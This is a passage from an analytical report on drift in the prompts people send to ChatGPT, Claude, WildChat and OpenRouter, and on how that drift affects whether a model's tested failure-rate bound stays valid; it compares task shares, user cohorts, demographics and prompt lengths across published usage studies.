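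It is less clear whether the drift comes from existing users changing or new users arriving. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied WildChat because it lets researchers follow a user over time. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, they concluded that people settle into a way of writing prompts within their first three to five conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that individual WildChat users usually changed much less than the traffic as a whole. This suggests that much of the drift comes from new users, although IP addresses don't reliably identify returning ones.

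### Does drift make answers worse?

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (April 2026), Parker Seegmiller and Sarah Masud Preum of Dartmouth College studied how drift in WildChat affects the quality of a model's answers. They used only the opening prompt and its reply from about 479,000 English conversations in the dataset's first release.

They divided these prompts in three ways:

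- **By time:** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 buckets of equal size. They call the buckets "months", but a busy period fills a bucket faster than a quiet one.
- **By user group:** They formed eight groups according to how early a person started using the service and how many prompts that person sent per day.
- **By place:** They chose nine places with enough data, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

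This gave them 192 settings in which a model trained on one set of prompts answered prompts from another: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places. They built 27 training sets and fine-tuned three fairly small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each, for a total of 81 models. In each setting, they compared the model with an "oracle", which had the same base model and amount of training data but was trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. For each of 100 test prompts, GPT-4o picked the better of the two models' answers or declared a tie.

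Seegmiller and Preum mainly used MAUVE, a similarity score for two sets of texts, to measure how different the prompts were. Pillutla and colleagues created it in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human writing. The software converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups similar prompts into clusters. It represents each set of prompts as a distribution over these clusters, with perhaps 10% in a cluster of poems and 3% in a cluster of debugging questions.

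If the two distributions are P and Q, the software then forms blends of them:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1

For each blend R, MAUVE calculates how far P and Q are from R. These distances trace a curve as λ changes, and the MAUVE score is the area under that curve. Two sets with the same distribution score 1, and sets with almost nothing in common score close to 0. A low score can mean that the later prompts include new kinds, which need new tests, or that the proportions of the old kinds have changed, which reweighting can correct for.

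| Comparison | Average MAUVE | Model lost to oracle | Model beat oracle | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 0.96 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Across time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Across user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Across places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Two random samples of 1,000 WildChat prompts have a MAUVE score of 0.96 instead of 1 because they differ slightly by chance. The average score across time is much lower, at 0.54, so the prompts changed. The longer the gap between the training data and the test prompts, the lower the MAUVE score tended to be and the more often the older model lost.

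### The 73% headline

The paper's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the three loss rates in the table, not a measure of how much worse the answers became. A model "loses" whenever GPT-4o prefers the oracle's answer, even if the difference is slight. If 16% of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each lose about 42% of them.

The result across time matters most for how long a bound stays valid, and it is modest. The older model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Excluding ties, it lost about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for two equal models. The headline figure is much higher because results across user groups and places make up two thirds of the average.

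The design probably makes the effect of time look smaller than it is. An oracle for month 5 learned from months 0 to 5, while the older model might have learned from months 0 to 2. About half of the oracle's training examples therefore came from the same months as the older model's. In the other comparisons, the two models learned from entirely different user groups or places.

The effect could also look larger because the models learned from the replies in WildChat as well as the prompts, and the share of replies written by GPT-4 models grew over time. An oracle with more recent data may have given better answers partly because it learned from better replies. Seegmiller and Preum don't report a loss rate for random splits, which would have shown how often a model loses to an oracle when the prompts haven't shifted. That baseline would be especially useful for the user groups and places,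 where a loss rate near 90% is surprisingly high for two models that differ only in 5,000 or 10,000 training examples.

The size of the measured shift does not reliably predict the size of the loss. User groups differ less than time periods do on MAUVE (0.61 against 0.54), yet the models lost almost twice as often across user groups. These two comparisons used different kinds of oracle, which may explain part of the gap. But user groups and places had the same kind of oracle, and their loss rates are nearly identical even though their MAUVE scores are 0.61 and 0.05. The score may be more informative within one kind of comparison. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the Tokyo model lost only 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts. A developer who wants to use such a score as an alarm would still have to find out how its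 values relate to failures in their own model.

The study measures answer quality in small fine-tuned models, not safety failures. Seegmiller and Preum started from a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations, so many of the prompts most likely to cause a safety failure were missing. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which does look for failures in WildChat, also left out conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before it sampled 100,000 transcripts. Seegmiller and Preum also compared models with each other, so an older model could lose to a fresher one even if its answers had not become worse. To test whether a failure-rate bound still holds, researchers would have to run one unchanged model on early and late prompts and count its failures on each.

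### Are later prompts longer and more specific?

Seegmiller and Preum also read some of the prompts. Later prompts tended to be longer and more explicit about format, while earlier ones were more casual. One early prompt was a request for sentences containing the word "impartial", and a later one contained detailed rules for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

This finding rests on 30 pairs of prompts for each of the three kinds of comparison, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. To show a contrast, they took the earlier prompt in each pair from the 10% most typical of the training data and the later prompt from the 10% least typical. If short, simple prompts are typical in every period, this method would pair them with long, elaborate ones even if nothing had changed. Hicke and Tomlinson also counted 145,547 conversations in the enlarged release that begin with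 the Midjourney template, so that example may reflect the popularity of one set of instructions more than a general change in how people write.

Hicke and Tomlinson's own measurements don't establish how prompt length changed, because they tracked the length of users' sentences rather than of whole prompts. They report a slight fall in sentence length in English WildChat conversations in one part of their paper, and a significant rise in another, where they compare quarters of the study period.

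WildChat's task mix changed greatly in about 18 months, which is evidence against the per-model view. The logs are also evidence against any version of the trigger view that relies on a single similarity score.

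## How the mix of tasks changed on commercial services

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their conversation logs private but publish the share of ChatGPT and Claude use that falls in each category. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hundreds of competing models, has done the same for its own traffic.

As with Copilot, trends on ChatGPT can differ from WildChat's. Writing grew and factual questions shrank on WildChat, while the opposite happened on ChatGPT from July 2024 onwards. The two periods barely overlap, however.

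### How OpenAI labels a message

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers did not read the messages. Software removed personal details, and then GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as translation, tutoring or computer programming. The researchers grouped these categories into seven topics.

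The researchers also gave the model up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because many messages are meaningless alone. In their example, a user types "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. They cut each message off at 5,000 characters because very long inputs can make the labels less consistent.

In the reported check on WildChat conversations, the model's labels correlated highly with human labels. They could still be less accurate on ChatGPT's own traffic, which comes from a much broader range of people.

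The same model labelled the messages from every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the trends. Classification errors can still distort the trends even if the error rates are constant, often by making a change look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier puts a tenth of health messages into other categories and a tenth of all other messages into health. If the true health share doubles from 10% to 20%, the measured share rises from 18% to 26%, a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.

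Chatterji and colleagues left out logged-out users, people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. A failure-rate bound for the whole service would also have to cover this traffic. Banned users may have sent many of the prompts that safety testers worry about.

### ChatGPT from July 2024 to September 2026

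Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages over the year to mid-2025. Seeking information, which covers facts, products and recipes, rose from 14% to 24%. Technical help (programming, calculation and data analysis) fell from 12% to about 5%. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, grew from 2% to just over 7%, helped by a new image feature. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, stayed at about 29%.

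Technical help's share of messages fell, but its volume roughly doubled between July 2024 and July 2025 because total traffic grew more than fivefold. If the model failed as often per technical message as before, users received about twice as many faulty technical answers a day, even though technical help had less weight in the overall failure rate.

OpenAI now publishes monthly task shares in *Signals individual data* (2026), which was updated on 26 October and covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% over those 26 months, a growth factor of 0.63. Seeking information rose from 16.7% to 20.2%, a factor of 1.21.

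Writing's share fell much faster at first, by 8.4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2025 and by 4.3 points in the next 15 months. A developer who assumed that the first year's rate would continue would have renewed the bound more often than this category required.

Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025 and stood at 28.1% in September 2026. Multimedia had reached 7.8% by mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that coding help fell to 4.6%. "Coding help" here probably means technical help as a whole, because the data dictionary OpenAI published with the first Signals release lists only the seven broad topics.

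In August 2026, seeking information overtook writing for the first time, by 20.7% to 20.6%, and in September writing was ahead again. Chance could produce a 0.1-point gap in a sample of a million messages. If a developer had chosen "a new category takes second place" as a trigger for renewal, it might have run new tests because of sampling noise.

### Two different answers for the same year

OpenAI used the same classifier prompts for Signals as Chatterji and colleagues, so the two sets of figures should roughly agree for the year they both cover. They are fairly close for writing but not for seeking information.

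| | Chatterji and colleagues, July 2024 to mid-2025 | Growth factor | Signals, July 2024 to June 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% to 24% | 0.67 | 34.1% to 25.7% | 0.75 |
| Seeking information | 14% to 24% | 1.71 | 16.7% to 18.3% | 1.10 |

Whether a bound is out of date could depend on which shares are used. Suppose a model fails in 0.3% of information-seeking messages and 0.03% of all others (these rates are invented). The overall failure rate would have risen by 40% in a year using the shares from Chatterji and colleagues, but by only 6% using the Signals shares.

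The difference is too large to be due to chance. Chatterji and colleagues averaged their shares over 28 days, or roughly 75,000 messages, which is enough to estimate a share to within about 0.3 percentage points.

Different sampling methods may explain part of the gap. Chatterji and colleagues took one message per conversation, while OpenAI now samples a million messages a month for Signals. Taking one message per conversation gives a quick factual question as much weight as a long editing session, so it could inflate the share of factual questions. But it should have inflated that share in July 2024 too, when Chatterji and colleagues' figure was lower than the one in Signals. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in the release.

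When OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample from the 100,000 messages used in the first release, it also recalculated the earlier months. A developer who compares current traffic with an old test sample should sample and label both the same way, or a change in method may look like traffic drift.

Another source of error is the random noise that OpenAI adds to its counts so that nobody can learn about an individual message from the published data. This noise should typically be a few dozen messages or fewer per count, according to the formula in the data dictionary. That is negligible for a worldwide share based on 100,000 messages, but it can matter for a small group of users.

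The choice of categories can change the direction of a trend. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities from O*NET, a standard US list of what people do in each occupation. In the United States, the activity "getting information" fell from 11.6% of work messages in early 2025 to 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Worldwide, the topic "seeking information" stayed between 10.7% and 12.1% of work messages for two years, then rose to 15.2% in September 2026. These figures cover different places, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer who watched only one could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

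### Claude

Programming makes up much more of Claude's traffic than of ChatGPT's. In a 2025 paper, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched 37% of Claude conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, while 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the year to June 2025 were about computer programming. The measures differ, and Handa and colleagues counted only conversations that might involve a job task. Chatterji and colleagues think that part of the gap also exists because the two services have different users.

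Anthropic tracks these shares in its Economic Index, a series of reports for which Claude matches each conversation to an O*NET task. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) used data from November 2025 and also began to divide conversations into work, personal use and coursework. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) compared those results with results from a sample taken from 5 to 12 February 2026.

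| Share of Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% | 0.79 |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% | 1.20 |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% | 0.63 |

On Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, work stayed at 46% of conversations and the entire change was a shift from coursework to personal use, assuming every conversation falls into one of those three types. Coursework shrank by the same factor in three months as writing on ChatGPT did in 26 months. School holidays account for part of the drop in coursework, and casual users who signed up from around February account for some of the growth in personal use. Personal questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance became more common.

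The fall in the top ten tasks' share from 24% to 19% may understate how much the shares of individual tasks changed. If some tasks dropped out of the top ten and others replaced them, the gains and losses partly cancel out in the total. On ChatGPT, the share of work messages taken up by the ten most common work activities also fell, from an average of 56.0% across 74 countries in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

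Coding has also been moving from Claude.ai to Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in API traffic. These tasks still made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February.

When customers move existing coding work from Claude.ai to the API, the task mix changes on both services but may hardly change across all traffic. The effect on a failure-rate bound therefore depends on whether the developer has stated a separate bound for each service or a single bound for all traffic.

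The move can still change what counts as one interaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks. A programmer who once had one long conversation on Claude.ai may now generate dozens of API records spread over several task labels. Anthropic says this is why the ten most common tasks made up about the same share of API traffic in February as in November, even though coding had grown.

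OpenAI's figures probably miss a similar shift, because Signals excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, so the fall in technical help on ChatGPT is poor evidence that people ask OpenAI's models for less programming. They may well ask for more through Codex, which has its own task mix and failure modes.

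Smaller uses can grow much faster than the broad categories. In Anthropic's API traffic, automated sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share between November and February. A test sample from November would contain few prompts of either kind.

These shares describe a whole service, but a bound applies to one model, and users choose models according to the task. In February, paying Claude.ai users used Opus, the most capable class of Claude models, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational tasks. A developer who tested Opus on the average mix of Claude.ai conversations would have given coding too little weight. When a company releases a new model beside an old one, some users will switch, and the old model's task mix can change even if the service's doesn't.

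The latest Economic Index report doesn't extend the comparison. In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its one-week samples with daily ones, combined chat with Cowork (a product for longer tasks), and added a classifier that labels what Claude produces. Of the conversations, 17% produced explanations, 15% documents and reports, 11% guidance, and about a sixth code and technical work.

The gap between that last figure and the 35% for computer and mathematical tasks in February doesn't by itself show a drop in programming, because the new classifier labels the output and the earlier one labeled the task. When a programmer asks why a piece of code is slow and gets an explanation, the new classifier can count the conversation as an explanation, though the request was a computing task. Anthropic expects that classifying Claude's work accurately "will remain a moving target".

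### OpenRouter

The largest change appears to have been on OpenRouter, where programming reportedly rose from about 11% of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in early 2025 to over 50% by November. Its share would have grown by a factor of about 4.5 in less than a year, more than that of any topic on ChatGPT.

The 11% is the less reliable of the two figures because it is for early 2025, before OpenRouter had consistent category tags. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of AI* that consistent tags were available only from May 2025, and they ask readers to treat the category findings as representative of mid-2025, not of the whole preceding year. Some of the apparent growth could therefore come from a change in labelling.

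OpenRouter labels a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, which still amounts to millions because the service handles billions of requests. But the sample includes only customers who agreed to the analysis in return for lower prices, so it may underrepresent companies with confidential code and overrepresent people on a tight budget.

A Google text-classification tool assigns the labels based on at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which is fewer than 200 English words. OpenRouter discards labels with a confidence below 50%. If a customer starts with general instructions for an assistant and then pastes in a long contract or a file of code, the label depends mostly on the instructions. This error is most likely in long requests, which also count most when shares are measured in tokens.

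Aubakirova and colleagues leave prompts without a clear category out of most of their analyses, which can raise the share of every other category. For example, if programming made up 30% of all tokens and unclassified prompts 40%, programming would make up 50% of the rest.

Token shares also give more weight to long requests. Suppose 80 people each send a chat request of 1,000 tokens and 20 programmers each send one of 4,000 tokens. Programming makes up 20% of requests but 50% of tokens. If programming requests became about eight times as long while all others stayed the same length, programming would go from 11% to 50% of tokens with no additional requests. Longer requests probably don't explain the whole rise, but a developer can't tell from token shares alone how much of it they explain.

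To bound failures per request, the developer needs each task's share of requests. Using token shares in the example above would give programming two and a half times its proper weight. The estimated failure rate would then be too high if programming requests failed more often than others, and too low if they failed less often.

OpenRouter's task shares also average over more than 300 models, and customers can switch between them easily. Open models from Chinese developers accounted for as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The overall task mix could have stayed the same while each model's mix changed a great deal.

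### Why the list of tasks can stay the same while the shares move

Of the three services, Anthropic's has the most reassuring evidence about traffic drift. Almost every task in its February 2026 sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample, and the report found far fewer new tasks than the previous one had. The share of jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks appearing in Claude's traffic barely changed between the two reports, at about 49%.

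The finding is compatible with large shifts in each task's share of traffic, because a task joins the list the first time somebody asks for it. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns a task, a sample of a million conversations will contain about ten examples. The task could then become a hundred times as common, reaching 0.1% of traffic, without adding anything to the list. As samples accumulate, fewer tasks remain to be discovered, so the list grows more slowly even if the shares keep changing.

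A fixed set of labels also makes traffic look more stable than it is. The classifier must assign each conversation to an O*NET task, and these tasks describe existing jobs, so questions about a new medicine or a new jailbreak are counted under old categories.

Broad categories also hide changes. Practical guidance on ChatGPT has stayed at 28% to 29% in the available figures, but it combines tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas and health. In the year to June 2025, tutoring made up 36% of the topic, how-to advice 30%, and creative ideas and health together about a third. Health questions could have doubled while requests for creative ideas fell, with no change in the total. OpenAI's other classifiers are finer, and *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses one with 53 categories. A developer whose model fails mainly on health questions would need to track health separately.

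If the list of tasks is stable, reweighting old test results can correct for much of the drift, but only if the developer ran enough tests in each category. A task that makes up 0.01% of traffic has about a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 3,000 prompts, so a list that Anthropic compiled from millions of conversations would include far more tasks than a typical test covers.

Categories that start small cause the same difficulty even when the test includes them. Multimedia accounted for 2% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024, so a sample of 3,000 messages from that month would have contained about 60 of them. If none of the 60 failed, the 95% upper bound on the category's failure rate would still be as high as 4.9%. This mattered little while multimedia was 2% of traffic, but a year later its share had more than tripled. Traffic on both ChatGPT and Claude has spread towards less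 common tasks, where a sample drawn in proportion to past use has the fewest prompts. A developer can prepare by testing small categories more heavily than their current share of traffic and then weighting the results by actual use.

Each task's share of traffic changed enough to weaken the case for the per-model view. The list of tasks stayed mostly the same, which supports the calendar view, because a developer could correct for much of the change in shares by reweighting its test results on fixed dates.

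## New users and changing habits

The task mix can change because new people arrive with different needs, or because existing users start asking for different things. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual WildChat users changed much less than traffic as a whole, so it might have been enough there to collect new test prompts from newcomers and keep the old prompts for everybody else. On ChatGPT, however, the shift from work to personal use came mostly from people who were already using the service.

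### Who joined ChatGPT

In the first few months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, about 80% of its active users had typically masculine first names, according to Chatterji and colleagues. The split was close to even in the first half of 2025, and by June, 52% of users had typically feminine names. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that these users were still a majority early that year.

The people sending the messages changed in a similar way. Rijo took these worldwide shares from the October 2026 Signals release:

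| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% | 1.23 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% | 0.78 |
| Ages 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% | 3.0 |

A random sample of 3,000 messages from July 2024 would have contained about 27 from people aged 65 or over, too few to support a bound below about 10% for that group.

In its August 2026 release, OpenAI reports that in almost every country, people over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier. Their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. OpenAI describes the worldwide change only as "a 5% higher share", which could mean an increase of five percentage points or 5% of the previous share. If the previous share were 35%, the new share would be 40% in the first case and just under 37% in the second.

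Worldwide averages also hide large differences between countries. Khandelwal reports in *How do Indians use ChatGPT?* that people aged 18 to 24 accounted for more than 52% of ChatGPT use in India in July 2024. Mikolaj reports in a Slovak blog post, *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?*, that people aged 35 to 54 sent about 39% of messages in Slovakia in September 2026, compared with 28.4% worldwide.

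ChatGPT use has also spread geographically. Since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest in percentage terms in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's June 2026 release. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users. Because ChatGPT has more than a billion users, a random sample of 3,000 prompts would include only about three from a language with a million users.

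OpenAI also publishes country rankings by messages per person, but these are less useful for a failure-rate bound. The Dominican Republic rose from 53rd to 44th in early 2026, but a small country can climb that far without noticeably changing the worldwide mix of prompts.

### First names, stated ages and message counts

OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so its researchers infer it from first names. Chatterji and colleagues matched the names of about 1.1 million users against several lists, including a worldwide dictionary of names and gender, popular names from US Social Security records, and lists of Brazilian and Latin American names. They left users out of the percentages if their name was missing or ambiguous, or if the lists disagreed about it. For the first Signals release, OpenAI accepted a match only if more than 95% of people with the name had the same gender.

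This method can be accurate for a group and still misclassify individuals. It also measures only people with classifiable names. If women in some countries more often have names that the lists don't cover, the estimate will be too low, and it will shift as those countries gain users. In its country comparisons, OpenAI leaves out any country where it can't classify at least half of active users.

Users report their own ages, and the figures exclude anyone who gave none. The figures also use each user's age at the time of each message, so part of the apparent influx of older users is existing users moving into older age groups. Over 26 months, roughly a fifth of people aged 25 to 34 turn 35.

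A group's share of users can differ from its share of messages. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) reports that 44% of both American men and American women use ChatGPT, but that 27% of men use chatbots every day, compared with 20% of women. Suppose a service has equal numbers of men and women, they use it daily at these rates, and each daily user sends ten times as many messages as each other user. Women would then be half of the users but send about 45% of the messages.

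Published accounts sometimes confuse shares of users with shares of messages. Khandelwal writes about the share of users in each age group in India, although Signals measures messages. Mikolaj warns against this mistake, since one active person can send more messages than several others together. A developer should weight test results by shares of messages if the stated bound is per message, and by shares of users if it is per user.

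### Work and personal use by cohort

Chatterji and colleagues had a language model judge whether each ChatGPT message was likely part of somebody's job. They gave the model "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work.

| ChatGPT messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
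| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |

To find out how much of this shift came from new users, the researchers grouped people by the quarter in which they first used ChatGPT. They then compared the non-work share among all users with the share among people who had joined by the end of June 2024. Both shares started at 53%, because the two groups were then practically the same people. By June 2025, the first group also included a year of newcomers, and its share had risen to 73%. The share among the earlier users rose closely with it. If newcomers had caused the whole shift, the earlier users' share would have stayed at 53%.

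The 20-point rise can be split into two parts. Let E be existing users' non-work share in June 2025, N the newcomers' share, and w the fraction of all messages that newcomers send:

change in non-work share = (E − 53%) + w × (N − E)

The first bracket is the rise that would have occurred if nobody had joined. The rest is the amount newcomers added because they differed from existing users. The researchers attribute more than two thirds of the growth to the within-cohort part. If they calculated it this way, existing users' non-work share must have reached at least 66%.

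The result depends on the method. In this invented example, each group sends half of all messages in June 2025, which gives the actual overall share of 73%:

| | Non-work share at the start | Non-work share in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users | 53% | 68% |
| Newcomers | 70% when they joined | 78% |

By the formula above, existing users account for 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. If an analyst instead measured how far each group has moved since it joined and weighted those movements by current messages, changed habits would account for 11.5 points, or 58%. The second figure is lower because the second method counts all of the newcomers' high starting share as an effect of their arrival, even though existing users were moving in the same direction. The formula is better for judging whether an old test sample would still fit if nobody new had joined.

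A cohort's consumer traffic can also change without anyone in the cohort developing a new habit. Suppose half of a cohort's messages on consumer accounts come from an office worker writing reports and half from her neighbour planning holidays. If the worker's employer buys a business account and she moves her reports there, the cohort's consumer messages become entirely personal.

Users' ages provide separate evidence that newcomers weren't the main cause. About 23% of messages from users under 26 were for work, and the share rose with age before dropping to 16% among users 66 and older. As the user base aged, the work share should have risen slightly, but it fell in every age group. There is similar evidence for writing. People with typically feminine names are relatively more likely to ask for writing help, but writing's share of messages fell even as these users sent a larger share of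 all messages.

The Signals figures show the same long-term trend, with work falling from 51.6% of messages in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. The remaining 67.8% is non-work, less than the 73% that Chatterji and colleagues found for June 2025. The two series come from different samples and also differ on topics, so this gap doesn't establish that people have gone back to using ChatGPT for work.

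### Existing users also send more messages

Chatterji and colleagues found that the average number of messages per active user rose in every cohort. They attribute the rise to better models and users' gradual discovery of new uses. The average can also rise when light users leave, because the remaining users always sent more messages.

The total number of messages from a cohort is more convincing, since people leaving can only reduce it. The total from the earliest cohort declined during 2023, started to grow again in late 2024, and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. Those who stayed must have increased their use enough to more than make up for those who left.

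A more recent estimate, from OpenAI's June 2026 release, is that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it can't fall, even if someone tries translation once and never returns to it. The six-month figures also cover only people who joined in roughly the first six weeks of the sample, which includes accounts created from 15 October 2025 and activity up to 31 May 2026.

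Heavier use matters for a per-user bound even if the task mix stays the same, because a person who sends 50% more messages will encounter about 50% more failures.

### Why long-standing Claude users look different

Anthropic found that in February 2026, Claude users who had signed up a year earlier used 38% of their conversations for personal purposes, compared with 44% for the newest users. Anthropic compared different people in the same week, while Chatterji and colleagues followed cohorts of ChatGPT users over a year, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

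ChatGPT shows the same pattern in a single snapshot, since later cohorts have sent a higher share of non-work messages than earlier ones. In the invented example above, 68% of existing users' messages in June 2025 are non-work, compared with 78% of newcomers'. An analyst looking only at that month might conclude that people turn to more serious uses as they gain experience, even though existing users' non-work share had risen by 15 points. Long-standing Claude users may also do more personal chatting than they once did, but we can't tell from a snapshot.

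Anthropic also found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, when the user had joined at least six months earlier. The gap narrowed to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points after it also adjusted for model, country and type of use.

One explanation is that people learn to write better prompts. Another is selection, because the first people to try a new tool may have been programmers and other technical users who would have done well from their first day. Anthropic's adjustments rule out the possibility that early users succeed only because they bring easier tasks, but the adjustments can't remove every difference in skill between people who attempt the same task.

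Survivorship could also produce the gap, since people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. A year later, 400 of the more successful users remain but only 100 of the others. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the remaining users average 76%, which is 6 points higher than a new group of sign-ups, even though nobody has learned anything.

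Whatever explains the gap between new and experienced users, a wave of new users could raise Claude's failure rate even if the task mix stayed the same. With a 4-point gap, an increase in newcomers from 30% to 50% of conversations would raise the share of unsuccessful conversations by 0.8 points. These are mostly ordinary failures to complete a task, so the effect on rare safety failures could be different. If people learn with experience, repeat tests should show fewer failures as the newcomers settle in. Survivorship would also lower the rate, but because people for whom the model worked badly had stopped using it.

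Ordinary newcomers may change Claude's traffic more than ChatGPT's, because Claude began with an unusually technical group of users. Casual newcomers account for part of the recent growth in personal use on Claude. Pew Research Center found that 9% of American men and 4% of women use Claude, whereas ChatGPT's users are evenly split between men and women. The two companies also classify use differently, since Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use, while OpenAI's classifier only separates work from non-work.

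### Users who stay with one model

The developer of a single model also needs to know how long its users stay. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a few early groups of users on OpenRouter kept using a model far longer than groups who started later. A few of the early groups reportedly still had about 40% of their users in month five. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the longer use to a close early match between those users' needs and the model's strengths.

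Even in these unusually loyal cohorts, about 60% of users had stopped using the model within five months. Some may have switched to another model on OpenRouter, but these departures alone could change the original model's traffic.

Retention measures how many users stay, regardless of what they ask. A customer who sends the same kind of request every month and one who moves from short coding questions to whole software projects both count as retained. High retention therefore can't justify keeping an old test sample.

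### Why prompts from new groups aren't enough

Suppose a hypothetical model fails on 0.01% of work messages and 0.14% of non-work messages. With the June 2024 mix, its overall failure rate is 0.079%, below the developer's stated bound of 0.1%. A year later, the developer notices that half of all messages come from newcomers, collects a large set of their prompts, and mixes them in equal parts with the old prompts. In the earlier example, newcomers' messages are 78% non-work and the old prompts are 53% non-work, so the combined sample is 65.5% non-work.

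On that sample the model fails 0.095% of the time, and the developer concludes that the bound still holds. But existing users' traffic is now 68% non-work, which raises the true overall share to 73% and the true failure rate to 0.105%. The developer corrected for demographics accurately but missed the higher failure rate by assuming that existing users still asked for the same things.

Prompts from new groups are still necessary when the failure rate depends on who is asking. If a model handles a health question worse in Burmese than in English, reweighting English prompts won't reveal it. The developer also needs recent prompts from existing users, or at least their current task mix, to reweight the old results. A random sample of current traffic would include new and existing users in the right proportions.

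ChatGPT's existing users moved towards personal use, so usage can change without a new group of users arriving. This is evidence against the per-model view and against any trigger based only on sign-ups or demographics. It favours the calendar and monitoring views.

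## Longer prompts, conversations and agent sessions

A model's traffic can change even when people keep asking for the same kinds of tasks. They may paste in longer documents, have longer conversations, or hand over a whole project instead of one step. These changes may not show up in the task mix, because a bug fix counts as programming whether it takes one reply or two hundred.

### Prompts and replies on OpenRouter

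Developers usually measure length in tokens, and 1,000 tokens of English are roughly 750 words. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and those tokens count towards the length of the reply even if the user never sees them.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, while the average completion (the model's output) grew from about 150 to 400. The pace is less certain because they date the growth to the past year in one place and to early 2024 onward in another. They also report that prompt and completion together averaged just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025, which is less than their figure for prompts alone, perhaps because the averages cover different periods. Using either figure, requests became roughly three to four times as long.

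Most of the growth in prompt length came from programming. Requests to write, understand or debug code routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed short and changed little. OpenRouter's category labels don't go back far enough to show what drove the earlier growth.

Programming also became a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic, which raises the average prompt length even if no prompt gets longer. For example, if programming prompts average 12,000 tokens and all others 3,000, the overall average is 3,900 when 10% of requests are for programming and 6,600 when 40% are.

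Prompts can get longer without users typing more, because software that calls a model through an API normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. If every message has 50 tokens and every reply 150, the tenth request contains 1,850 tokens, of which the user has just typed 50. OpenRouter's averages therefore combine the effects of longer documents, longer conversations and agents that make many calls in a row. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the growth in completion length mostly to reasoning tokens, so the answers people read may have lengthened much less.

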